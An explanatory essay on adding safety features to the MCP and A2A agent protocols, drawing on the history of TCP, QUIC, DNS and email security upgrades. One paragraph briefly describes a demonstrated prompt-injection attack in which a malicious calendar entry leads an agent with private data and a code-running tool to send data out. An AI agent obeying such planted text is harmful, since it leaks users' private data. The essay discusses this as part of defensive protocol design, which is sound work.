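# Can safety features be added to agent interoperability protocols once they become entrenched?

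## Agent protocols and the safety features they might need

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a flight. An agent protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules for communication between agents and other software, including other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), created by Google, lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Without such protocols, developers have to write a separate adapter for each pair of agent and tool, or each pair of agents.

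Hundreds of independent companies now build on these two protocols. As their number grows, it becomes harder for any one of them to change the rules, and any protection the designers left out has to be added to software that many different owners already run. How hard that is depends heavily on the protection. A maker of chat software can immediately start asking users to approve deletions, without anyone else's permission. Proof that an agent is acting for a given person is harder to add, because it is useless until the services that receive it can check it.

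### A tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete old log files from a company drive. The user types into a program called the *host*. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, handles user consent and interacts with the model. A *server* is a program that offers tools, in this case one called `delete_files`. For each server it uses, the host starts a *client*, a component that communicates only with that server.

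The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it accepts. The host puts this list in front of the model, which picks `delete_files` and fills in the file names. At this point the host can stop and ask the user for approval. If the user agrees, or if the host never asks, the client writes a message in JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function in another program by sending its name and inputs as text:

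```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": { "paths": ["jan.log", "feb.log", "mar.log"] }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities.

Companies often place a gateway between client and server to route agent traffic, apply policy to it and record it. One open-source example is agentgateway, which the networking company Solo.io created and the Linux Foundation accepted as a project in August 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). A gateway can block a deletion request before it reaches the server.

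If the message gets through, the server checks the inputs and the caller's permissions. It may then do the work at once or ask first. In an almost identical example from the release candidate that Model Context Protocol (2026) published in May, the server replies that it needs input and attaches the question "Delete 3 files?". The client collects the user's answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. The server deletes the files and returns a result, the client passes it to the host, and the model tells the user the job is done.

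Each part can have a different owner. The maker of the AI application supplies the host and client, and the user's employer typically runs the gateway. The server belongs to the company that holds the data, unless it is a small program on the user's own machine.

### A hand-off from one agent to another

An agent uses A2A when it needs another agent. For example, a travel assistant might use it to ask an airline's agent to find seats. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how such an exchange works. The airline publishes an Agent Card at a fixed address on its website. The card is a JSON file that lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where others can reach it and the login it requires. The assistant fetches the card, picks the first listed connection method it supports, and sends its request.

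The airline's agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a state. The task moves from submitted to working, may pause while the agent waits for more input or for authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Meanwhile the assistant can check the state repeatedly, hold a connection open for updates, or give the airline's agent a web address to send notifications to. A completed task produces an *artifact*, here perhaps a list of seats with prices.

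The assistant never sees the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan, so competitors can cooperate without opening their systems to each other. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that the same opacity makes it harder to find faults and to decide who is liable for them, and that production use will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. The airline's agent will often call MCP servers of its own, so one user request can pass through both protocols.

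### Who maintains the protocols, and how far they have spread

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. It operates under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic donated MCP when the Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). By 22 October, the foundation had 305 member organisations, including a large Canadian bank and the US standards agency NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

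The best figures for MCP's adoption are downloads of its SDKs, the libraries that most developers use instead of implementing the protocol themselves. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the main SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. It also counted more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models, which millions of people use daily. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but build systems alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in seven months.

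A2A has no comparable count. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims the backing of more than 150 organisations and built-in support on the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but this doesn't show how much traffic the protocol carries. The most informative deployment is at Huawei, which has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and the agents inside other companies' apps.

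### Sorting safety features by who must change

Here, a safety feature is any protocol element that helps people identify, limit, check or stop what an agent does, including ordinary login security. The features below are grouped by who has to ship new software before they have any effect. This grouping does not come from either specification.

Asking the user before a destructive action requires a change only to the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call. In standards language, SHOULD is a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while MUST is a requirement. The feature is therefore optional, and many people opt out. In a March post on tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observed that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes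 instead.

A host can do much more on its own. The same post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, a session in which an agent can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send data out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that exploits this combination, using a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. No single server can detect the combination, because MCP isolates servers from one another. Every tool in the session is visible to the host, so the host can require approval once all three conditions are present.

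Labels saying what a tool can do require a server that writes them and a client that reads them. MCP has had four since March 2025: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches the outside world. They are optional, and many servers omit them. A malicious server can also lie, so clients MUST treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. In the spring of 2026, MCP had drafts for richer labels and for a preflight check on what a call would do. Adoption is a worry, though. MCP has a separate set of labels for the intended audience and priority of content. In the roadmap they updated on 16 November, MCP's maintainers concede that most implementers have not adopted this set, and they raise the possibility of dropping it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

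Signed Agent Cards, which A2A added in version 1.0 in March 2026, also require action at both ends, because one side must sign the card and the client must check the signature. The signature ties the card's contents to a key, so the client can detect tampering. Without it, an attacker who alters the card can send calls to a different host or remove a login requirement, as *Card Signing*, from the agent framework AG2, explains. AG2 makes signing and checking separate choices, and the specification allows this. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, cards may carry signatures and clients should verify them when present. But an attacker who can rewrite a card can usually delete its signature too, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will not detect the change.

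Agent protocols might also need a way to stop a single task. An A2A client can cancel a task that has not yet ended, and MCP offers `tasks/cancel` in an optional extension.

**Tracing requests also depends on intermediaries.** To follow one request through several systems, investigators need each system to log it under a shared identifier. The July 2026 revision of MCP standardized the names of the fields that hold such identifiers, using a web standard called Trace Context. Sending them is optional, and the trail breaks if the host, a server or any gateway that starts a new request fails to pass the identifier along. Even when the trail is complete, each party keeps its own logs and could alter them. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents sign each log entry and chain it to the one before. The paper presents only a design and leaves performance tests and deployment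 experience to later publications.

Nearly everyone would have to adopt a system for agent identity and delegated authority, because these are useful only where strangers recognise them. MCP has authorisation, but *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the project's leads, says that it centres on a person approving access in a browser. A growing share of callers are agents that run in the cloud for a user who is absent, or that start sub-agents which ought to have less authority than their parent. Servers use pasted API keys and long-lived tokens for these callers as a stopgap. The November roadmap assigns the problem to a working group that is still forming, and delegated identity for agents will remain a proposal until the next specification release, due on 30 March 2027.

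Agent protocols are further from having a signal that stops a whole chain of agents. Cancelling the airline agent's task does not stop the agents it has delegated work to unless each agent passes the cancellation on, and A2A gives the caller no way to see whether they did.

Fewer parties have to agree to a new safety feature when one organisation controls all the systems involved. A bank that runs its own hosts, gateway, servers and identity system can introduce delegated authority within months. MCP already has a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets a company centrally manage its staff's access to servers. Nearly everyone has to adopt a feature only in the open case, where an agent deals with organisations that its owner has no existing relationship with.

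### What happens when the recipient ignores the feature

Features added to a protocol late have to work alongside older software, which commonly skips any JSON field it does not recognise. Protocols rely on this behaviour to grow. It allows a safety feature to be added without necessarily breaking older software, but it also means that software may ignore the feature.

A recipient can safely ignore a safety feature if doing so leaves everyone no worse off than before the feature existed. An old client that ignores the signature on an Agent Card, for example, runs the same risk as it did before cards were signed. Ignoring a feature is dangerous when the sender has already taken a risk because it expects the recipient to comply. Someone who gives an agent a payment token capped at €400 might well not have given it any spending power without the cap. A cap therefore needs a must-understand rule,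 which requires a recipient that cannot interpret the cap to refuse the whole request. A2A has the beginnings of such a rule, since *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists "requirement declarations" among the improvements to its extensions. A must-understand rule is no use for a stop order, because refusing the order helps nobody. The sender instead has to find out, before handing over the task, whether the recipient is able to stop.

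The consequences of ignoring a tool label depend on the label. A client that overlooks "read-only" asks the user one needless question, while a client that overlooks "destructive" may delete files without asking. MCP's designers addressed this by making an unlabelled tool count as destructive and open to the outside world by default, so clients should be careful with it. Clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

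Protection is most robust when the party that wants it also controls the action. For example, if a server sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" and the client cannot process it, the server does not delete the files.

| Feature | Status, late 2026 | Who must change | If the recipient ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host asks the user before a destructive call | Recommended | Host alone | Nothing to ignore; no message changes |
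| Server asks for confirmation during a call | Optional | Both ends | Safe: the action does not happen |
| Labels on tools | Optional; richer ones in draft | Both ends | Safe only if the client assumes the worst |
| Signed Agent Cards | Optional | Both ends | Client is as exposed as before |
| Stop signal for one task | In A2A; optional extension in MCP | Both ends | Dangerous: work continues |
| Shared identifiers in logs | Optional | Both ends and intermediaries | Gap in the record |
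| Agent identity and delegated authority | Proposed | Nearly everyone | Dangerous: limits vanish |
| Stop signal for a whole chain | No standard form | Nearly everyone | Dangerous: hired agents carry on |

### A delegation token, party by party

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book a flight for at most €400. The assistant delegates the task to a specialist flight agent over A2A, and the flight agent calls the airline's booking tool over MCP. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, describes the two usual ways to authorise such a call. The agent can use a token that the traveller granted, or its operator can use a service account that belongs to no particular traveller. Neither works well when one agent delegates to another.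 If the assistant simply forwards the traveller's token, the airline cannot tell whether the call comes from the traveller or the flight agent. If the flight agent uses a service account, the airline does not know which traveller the call is for.

A delegation token would state that the flight agent acts for this traveller, may make one booking, may spend up to €400 and has an hour to do it. RFC 8693, an existing standard that the MCP roadmap names, lets a program trade one token for another, so the assistant could exchange broad authority for narrow. These parties would have to upgrade:

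1. The **host** has to put the limits to the traveller in understandable terms and request a token that contains them.
2. The **authorisation server that issues the token** has to support the exchange and name both the traveller and the agent.
3. The **flight agent** has to accept the token over A2A and use it in place of its own account. If it hires a further agent, it has to obtain a narrower token still.
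4. **Every gateway** on the route has to let the token through. One that substitutes its own credentials erases the chain.
5. The **airline's authorisation server** has to trust the issuer, which may be a company it has no contract with.
6. The **airline's MCP server** has to check the token and compare the price with the cap before it books.
7. The **booking system behind that server** has to change as well if the airline wants its own records to show who acted. Tool servers use their own credentials on behalf of many callers, a position that the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the classic "confused deputy", in which a program can lend its powers to someone not entitled to them.

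New SDK releases could bring the token format to most of these parties, but a library cannot define what counts as the price of a flight, such as whether baggage is included. Zou and colleagues propose that each issuer sign the limits into the credential so that no agent further down the chain can widen them. This is a good defence against a dishonest flight agent, but not against an airline server that verifies the signature without reading the cap.

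Suppose that server is the only party that hasn't upgraded. If it treats the token as ordinary proof of consent, it may sell a €900 ticket, and nobody earlier in the chain can prevent the sale. If it rejects tokens it does not recognise, the traveller's money is safe but the booking fails. With a customer waiting, the flight agent's operator then has a reason to use an old API key that still works.

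## How internet protocols lost the ability to change, and how fast

The flight booking goes wrong because a single party has not upgraded. Engineers have faced the same difficulty for decades in the protocols that carry internet traffic. Most of these protocols have extension points, which are places for later additions. TCP, which delivers data reliably between two computers, has a field for options. DNS, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has tens of thousands of spare numbers for new kinds of record. People who tried to use these extension points often couldn't, because software already installed across the internet mishandled anything new. When installed systems prevent changes that a protocol's specification still permits, the protocol is said to have ossified.

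### How a protocol ossifies

In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), Thomson and Pauly (2021) trace the problem mainly to ordinary mistakes and neglect. They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols.

A protocol starts to lose its ability to change with its first implementations. A developer building software for version 1 cannot properly test how it will respond to version 2, because version 2 does not exist yet. Teams in a hurry to launch may put off writing the code that handles new versions. Some software therefore ships with a bug that makes it crash, close the connection or never reply when it receives an unfamiliar value.

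If a program mishandles unfamiliar values, nobody notices until someone sends one, which may take years. This can happen even in a field that is constantly used, if the same few values always appear in it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has a field listing the signature methods a program supports, and some implementations broke when engineers introduced new methods. Browsers use another TLS field to tell the server which website they want. Its designers allowed for several types of name but standardized only one, the domain name. Implementations now treat the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up hope of adding another type.

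Bugs also occur between the two ends of a connection. Firewalls, proxies and other intermediaries, known as middleboxes, read messages in transit, and their programmers wrote them for the traffic that existed at the time. *Why ossification*, from HTTP/3 explained, says that middleboxes usually change more slowly than browsers and servers. An old firewall may therefore drop or delay a message that both ends would have handled correctly.

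These scattered bugs block a change because they discourage anyone from adopting it first. Suppose a browser maker turns on a new feature and 0.5% of its users can no longer open their bank's website. The fault lies in the bank's firewall, but the site still works in a rival browser, so users blame the browser that changed. Thomson and Pauly say developers are far less likely to adopt a change if it makes their software less reliable than competing software, even in rare cases.

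To go ahead anyway, the browser maker would have to trace each failure to a product, agree on a fix with its manufacturer, contact the people who run it and wait for them to install the new version. Withdrawing the feature is easier. The new value then stays rare, and other developers go on releasing software that has never encountered it. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) describes a "deployment impossibility cycle" for middleboxes. A change can't spread until it works with a huge range of middleboxes, but their manufacturers adapt only after it has spread.

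### Accidents and deliberate blocking

RFC 9170 (Thomson and Pauly) covers only extensions that fail by accident and explicitly excludes those that someone blocks on purpose, as firewall owners often do with anything unfamiliar. A manufacturer's bug fix won't remove a deliberate block, which lasts until its owner agrees to lift it.

Google ran into deliberate obstacles with QUIC, the protocol it launched in 2013 as a faster replacement for TCP on the web. QUIC runs over UDP, a much simpler protocol that most networks already let through. In November 2016, 4.4% of the video clients that tried QUIC could not use it. Langley and colleagues found that most of them were on corporate networks, probably behind company firewalls, although some paths may have been unable to carry packets of QUIC's size. Another 0.3% were on networks that seemed to slow QUIC traffic down. That share was 1% in June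 2015, and Google reduced it by asking network operators to remove or raise their limits.

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a network drops unusual packets by mistake or on purpose. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) describes a tool that scans the whole internet by sending each address a request to open a connection. When these requests carry no TCP options, which the protocol allows, the scan finds 1.5–2.0% fewer web services than when they carry at least one of the usual four. Some of the missing services may sit behind firewalls that filter out scanners. However, removing another obvious fingerprint of the tool did not change the response rate, which is weak evidence that these networks were just built for packets that look normal and aren't deliberately blocking scanners.

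Deliberate blocking probably matters more for agent protocols than it did for most of the protocols in RFC 9170. Companies install agent gateways to enforce policy, so a gateway that rejects a request with an unknown field may be doing what its owner wants. Most of the remedies recommended in RFC 9170 assume that nobody is trying to stop the change.

### Why a small failure rate is enough

Suppose a fraction p of installed systems reject a new protocol element, and a request that uses it has to pass through n systems. If the systems are independent, the request succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

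| Systems that reject the element | 1 party | 3 parties | 7 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 59.9% |

The flight booking involved at least seven parties. If 1% of the systems of each kind reject the delegation token, about 7% of bookings fail. To keep failures to one booking in a thousand, no more than about one system in 7,000 can reject the token.

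Measurements of TCP suggest realistic values for p. *MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE* (2020) tested servers by sending them a TCP option with an unassigned number. Between 0.03% and 1.5% of the servers failed, depending on the sample, while middleboxes caused failures in at most about 0.05% of cases. Seven parties that each failed 1.5% of the time would together break about one request in ten.

Much lower failure rates can cancel a feature's benefit. Suppose a feature saves one network round trip, which takes around 50 milliseconds for an average user in the United States according to Langley and colleagues, but on a faulty path the user waits ten seconds before the software falls back to the old method. If 0.5% of paths are faulty, the average saving is zero. The same users also face the delay every time, because a faulty firewall rejects the feature on each attempt.

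The formula overstates the problem when the parties share code. If all seven used the same SDK, they would all accept the new element or all reject it, so adding more parties would not lower the chance of success. Shared code helps agent protocols in this way, but it doesn't help with code that each company writes for itself, such as the airline's price check.

### TCP options: one extension survived and another did not

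A TCP connection starts with a SYN packet from the client and a SYN/ACK reply from the server. A new feature is on if both packets carry its option. A server that doesn't recognise an option is supposed to ignore it. Engineers defined widely used options in 1981, 1988, 1992 and 1996, and in 2011 the one from 1996 was still the newest in common use.

Honda, Nishida and colleagues tested whether a new TCP option would get through existing networks (*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, 2011). Between September 2010 and April 2011, they and a group of volunteers ran a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries. The program used an option that no known middlebox supported and connected to the team's server, which was on a network free of middleboxes. The team compared what one end sent with what the other received to see what had happened on the way.

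Middleboxes removed the option on 14% of paths for unencrypted web traffic, 6% for encrypted web traffic and 4% for a port with no assigned use. No path dropped the packet. Mobile networks removed the option most often, with 8 out of 20 doing so for unencrypted web traffic. In 16 of the 20 removals across all networks on the unencrypted web port, a proxy answered the client itself and opened its own connection to the server. Such a proxy has to support a new option before the feature can work, so it is harder to upgrade than a firewall that only needs to let the option pass. The true rates may have been different, because the volunteers came mainly from standards and research circles and 41 of the networks were in Japan.

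Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits. At least a quarter of the paths they tested interfered with TCP in some way beyond basic firewalling. For unencrypted web traffic, 18% of paths rewrote the sequence numbers that track the bytes in a connection.

Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several routes such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network, had to work around middleboxes. Splitting a single numbered stream between the routes would have been simplest, but it would have left gaps in the numbering on each route, which many middleboxes mishandle. The designers therefore gave each route its own numbering and added a second set of numbers for the combined stream. They counted positions from the start of the connection, in case a firewall had rewritten the absolute numbers, and included a checksum to detect altered data. If the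 new options are missing at the start, the connection continues as ordinary TCP. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) also attributes the extension's resistance to middleboxes to design work done for that purpose.

Multipath TCP survived the middleboxes but did not become popular. *From Single Lane to Highways* (2021) reported that it made up at most 0.4% of traffic, mainly because few clients and servers supported it. The paper also describes an earlier survey that overcounted the servers supporting it, because some middleboxes echoed the option back even when the server did not support it. In an agent protocol, a similar echo could lead a sender to treat a spending cap as enforced when the recipient has no code to enforce it.

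TCP Fast Open fared worse. It saves a round trip by letting a returning client put data in its first packet, along with a cookie that the server issued on an earlier visit. If a middlebox cleanly removes the Fast Open option, the client can still open an ordinary connection. But *Lessons learned*, a slide deck by Paasch, an Apple engineer, describes middleboxes that let the opening packets through and broke the connection later, so measurements that covered only the opening missed the fault.

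The Firefox developer dragana reported one such failure in *Gmail problem with TFO and TLS1.3*. A connection to Gmail worked until the user paused for about ten seconds, after which the browser's packets went unanswered. This happened only when Fast Open was combined with TLS 1.3, and Chrome on Linux behaved the same way. Firefox 57 shipped in 2017 with Fast Open switched off. Another developer, mcmanus, attributed that decision to the behaviour of "some network devices" in *Disable TFO (TCP Fast Open) for 57*.

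Defences against these failures reduced the use of Fast Open even on healthy paths. When Linux detected a likely fault, it turned Fast Open off for all destinations, first for an hour and then for twice as long each time the fault returned. Moerbeek (2021), in *TCP Fast Open not so fast*, calls this mechanism "extremely aggressive" and had to disable the mechanism to keep using Fast Open in his DNS software.

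Thomson and Pauly say that very few network paths were intolerant of Fast Open in absolute terms, but that these were enough to prevent its deployment. They leave out some other causes. Fast Open only helps a client that returns to the same network address, and large sites often spread their visitors over many addresses. Langley and colleagues also blame slow operating system upgrades. In *Enhanced Performance and Privacy for TLS over TCP Fast Open*, Sy (2019) warned browser makers of privacy problems in the design, and Mozilla later deprecated Fast Open in every version of Firefox.

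Both extensions were meant to improve performance, so the user loses little when a connection falls back to ordinary TCP. Honda and colleagues contrast Multipath TCP with Tcpcrypt, a proposed extension that encrypts the connection. Once encryption is on, applications depend on it, and silently falling back to ordinary TCP would expose their data. Silently dropping many agent safety features would likewise remove protection that applications depend on.

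Engineers have discussed enlarging the space for TCP options since at least 2004, but *TCP Extended Data Offset Option* (Touch and Eddy, 2025), a proposal to do so, was still a draft in May 2025. According to a different IETF draft (2025), older middleboxes and hardware accelerators discard packets that use that draft's new header value. Also in May 2025, 14 years after Honda's measurements, Hilal (2025) was surveying network operators about how their equipment treats options, in *Survey on Filtering of TCP Options in the Internet*.

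### The IP version field

Every packet on the internet follows the Internet Protocol (IP) and starts with a four-bit version number, so that devices can tell how to read the rest of the packet. This mechanism failed when engineers introduced IPv6 in the 1990s to succeed IPv4. Some equipment for Ethernet, the most common kind of wired local network, read every IP packet as if it had the IPv4 layout, whatever its version number.

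The 1998 standard for sending IPv6 over Ethernet avoided the problem with the version field by using a new EtherType, the code in each Ethernet frame that identifies the protocol inside it. This worked because networks already carried many different EtherTypes. Even so, Iurman and Donnet note in *The Razor's Edge* that IPv6 adoption has grown only in the last decade. The version field explains little of this delay, since the new EtherType dealt with that problem early on.

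Other parts of IPv4 also became fixed. Routers process packets that carry IP options more slowly, and Honda and colleagues wrote in 2011 that these options had been unusable for twenty years. The 1981 specification set aside an eighth of all addresses for the future without saying how equipment should treat them. Engineers later assigned half of these to multicast, which sends one packet to many receivers. The other half, about 268 million addresses, remains unusable despite an address shortage, because every device on every possible route would have to accept them.

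### New DNS record types

DNS stores each kind of information about a domain, such as its network address or its mail servers, in a record with a numbered type. Adding a type should only require a new number, but much of the installed DNS software could not handle unfamiliar types. According to Thomson and Pauly, developers would have needed years of coordination before they could rely on a new type.

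Instead, they used TXT records, which hold free text and which existing software already accepted. One example is SPF, a list of the servers allowed to send email for a domain. The drawback is that software that needs the SPF list has to fetch all of a domain's TXT records and pick out the right one.

In 2003, RFC 3597 set out how DNS software should store and pass on record types it does not recognize. Once enough operators had installed software that followed it, new types became safe to use. SPF still stayed with TXT records. It received its own record type in 2006, but hardly anyone used that type, and the 2014 version of the SPF standard dropped it.

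Even a record type that works technically can spread slowly. The HTTPS record lets a browser learn, before it connects, that a website supports HTTP/3, the version of the web's protocol that runs over QUIC. In 2026, the IETF's *A Browser's Perspective* presented data from Firefox's test builds, in which the browser learned of HTTP/3 support this way for only 7% of connections, and almost no domains published the record. Browsers can already learn of HTTP/3 support another way after a first visit, so site owners have little reason to add the record quickly.

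### Early QUIC

QUIC's designers knew this history and encrypted most of the packet header so that intermediaries could not depend on it. A few fields had to stay readable, including a set of flags at the start of each packet. *QUIC as a solution to protocol ossification* (Corbet, 2018), a report on a talk by a Google developer, describes how a middlebox vendor "promptly ossified" these flags and packets disappeared when Google set a new one.

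Langley and colleagues describe a brand of firewall that had an option to block QUIC, which it recognised by the flags in the packets. Until October 2016 the option worked, and browsers behind the firewall used TCP instead. Google then changed one bit of the flags. After that, the firewall let the first packets of a connection through and blocked those that followed, so browsers began to use QUIC and then lost the connection. Their usual fallback to TCP didn't work, because it wasn't designed for this pattern of loss.

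Google restored the old flags in all its clients. It then contacted the firewall's manufacturer, which corrected the recognition rule and sent customers the fix over the following month. Google still did not know whether other products depended on other visible bits, and had no way to find out across the whole internet.

This was an unintended effect of a deliberate block. Agent gateways could fail in the same way if they identify dangerous requests by one visible field. If a new version of the protocol moved that field, a gateway could let part of an exchange through and stop the rest.

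### How long it took

| Protocol element | In use from | Found hard to change by | Gap in years | What had fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP options | 1981 | About 1991 | 10 | Routers that process them slowly |
| IP version field | 1981 | 1998 | 17 | Ethernet devices built for IPv4's layout |
| DNS record types | 1987 | 2003 | 16 | DNS software that mishandled unknown types |
| TCP options | 1981 | 2011 | 30 | Proxies and firewalls that remove unknown options |
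| QUIC flags | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | One firewall's rule for recognising QUIC |

Both the starting dates and the later dates are rough. The starting dates for IP, TCP and DNS are those of their specifications. For the IP version field and DNS, the later date is that of the standard that worked around the problem, which engineers must have noticed earlier. For TCP options, it is the date of Honda's study, although other researchers had already examined in 2005 how middleboxes treat these options.

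The gaps are therefore upper limits, and they partly reflect how often anyone tried to make a change, since a field can be stuck for a decade before someone finds out. Google found the problem in QUIC quickly because it altered the protocol constantly and could watch the results across its own browser and servers. The table shows that even a young protocol can ossify within three years while its designers are actively trying to prevent it, but not that ossification has become ten times faster since the 1980s.

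These cases also can't show how common ossification is, because engineers remember them for going wrong. Thomson and Pauly also describe successes. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required devices to discard any message with a different version number. Older devices did so when later versions appeared, and the upgrade apparently went well. Email and HTTP accept new header fields without significant trouble, since programs generally ignore fields they don't need. MCP and A2A messages consist of named fields and often travel over HTTP, which makes them more like these successes than like TCP options.

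### What makes it faster or slower

When more teams implement a protocol independently, they make more distinct mistakes, and more organisations have to act before a new feature is dependable. A shared library reduces both problems, but only if the companies using it install its updates.

**Intermediaries can delay new features even in a well-designed protocol.** SIP, which sets up internet phone calls, uses the same kind of header fields as email and HTTP. But many phone networks route calls through a system that receives each call and starts a new one to the other side. These systems generally drop fields they don't support, so a new feature won't work until their operators upgrade them, though the calls usually still go through. When agents pass on tasks over A2A, a spending limit or a tracing identifier can be silently lost in the same way.

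Frequent change keeps a protocol flexible. Email software constantly receives header fields that its developers did not foresee, and a program that failed on them would be useless within days. But the changes have to exercise the part of the protocol that will matter later. Regularly adding new fields in one place does not test version negotiation or an unused extension point. How often a protocol must change to stay flexible also varies, and Thomson and Pauly give no general figure.

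How long a mistake in a protocol lasts depends on how long the systems that use it stay installed. Langley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even simple changes to TCP could take more than a decade to reach significant use. TCP is usually part of the operating system, and many users run systems that are several years out of date. Google put QUIC into applications such as its browser instead, so that it could change the protocol through ordinary application updates. But it could not update other companies' firewalls. In a comment below Corbet's article, a reader who works for a middlebox manufacturer complained that businesses and internet providers tend not to install the fixes vendors release for new protocols until they have to.

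## Security features added late to email, the web, naming and routing

Email, the web, DNS and internet routing came into wide use without a reliable way to check where a message came from. Engineers later added protection to each, with uneven results. Encrypted connections now carry almost all web browsing, but about 93% of domain names still lack working signatures on their DNS records.

Security features may spread when the first organisations to adopt them benefit even if nobody else follows, or when a few large organisations turn away anyone who lacks them, and stall otherwise. This explanation fits web encryption and DNS signatures fairly well and email partly, but it doesn't fit the most recent case, post-quantum encryption.

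### HTTPS

Browsers have fetched web pages over HTTP since 1991. HTTP sends everything as plain text, so anyone along the route can read or alter it. In 1995 the browser maker Netscape published SSL, the forerunner of TLS, to encrypt the connection. HTTPS is HTTP sent over an encrypted connection of this kind. A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site.

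A website that adopted HTTPS benefited immediately. Browsers soon supported it, so a shop could protect its customers' card numbers even if other shops did not. Yet *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS at only around 30–45% in 2015, twenty years after SSL appeared. Certificates usually cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. Owners of sites without logins or payments had little reason to do this.

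The HTTPS share was 95–99% by about 2020. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in 2015, with software that obtains and renews them automatically. Browsers also began to warn users about HTTP sites. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) dates Chrome's "Not Secure" label to 2018, too late to have started the rise.

The remaining HTTP traffic suggests that easy certificates mattered a lot. Most of it goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Many networks use that same address, so no certificate authority can verify who owns it, and getting a trusted certificate is still complicated. On Linux, 84% of page loads used HTTPS overall, but Thompson and colleagues found nearly 97% when they counted only public sites.

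Chrome waited until October 2026, when HTTP was rare, to start asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that while HTTP was still common, Chrome could only label such sites, because a stronger warning would have disrupted browsing. But the label appeared only after the browser had exposed the user's data, and many users overlooked it. In a trial of the new warning, the median user saw it less than once a week. Users can still click through the warning and connect over HTTP.

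### Email authentication

SMTP, the protocol that has carried email since 1982, lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Engineers specified three additions between 2006 and 2015. The first, SPF, lists the servers permitted to send a domain's mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC checks that SPF or DKIM has succeeded for the domain in the "From" line. Through a published DMARC policy, the domain's owner can ask receiving servers to do nothing about messages that fail (`p=none`), treat them as suspicious (`p=quarantine`) or reject them (`p=reject`).

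Domain owners have to publish the records and sign their mail, and mailbox providers have to check both. An early adopter benefits as soon as a few large providers check, because they handle so much of the world's mail. But a company that chooses `p=reject` risks having its own invoices rejected if it hasn't authorised the billing service that sends them.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail from February 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025, and Gmail started rejecting messages that broke its rules that November, according to DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026). Slavin reports in *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* that 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages reached Gmail inboxes in 2024, a 65% drop.

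The rules did much less to stop forgery, because all three companies accept `p=none`. Berezin (2026) found DMARC records at 458,467 of the million most popular domains, but only 46.9% of those, or about 21% of the million, had a policy that quarantines or rejects all failing mail. DMARCguard, which sells DMARC services, scanned 5.5 million domains in early 2026 and found that 30.4% had a record and 12.8% had an enforced policy. Its rates are probably lower because its larger sample includes more obscure domains.

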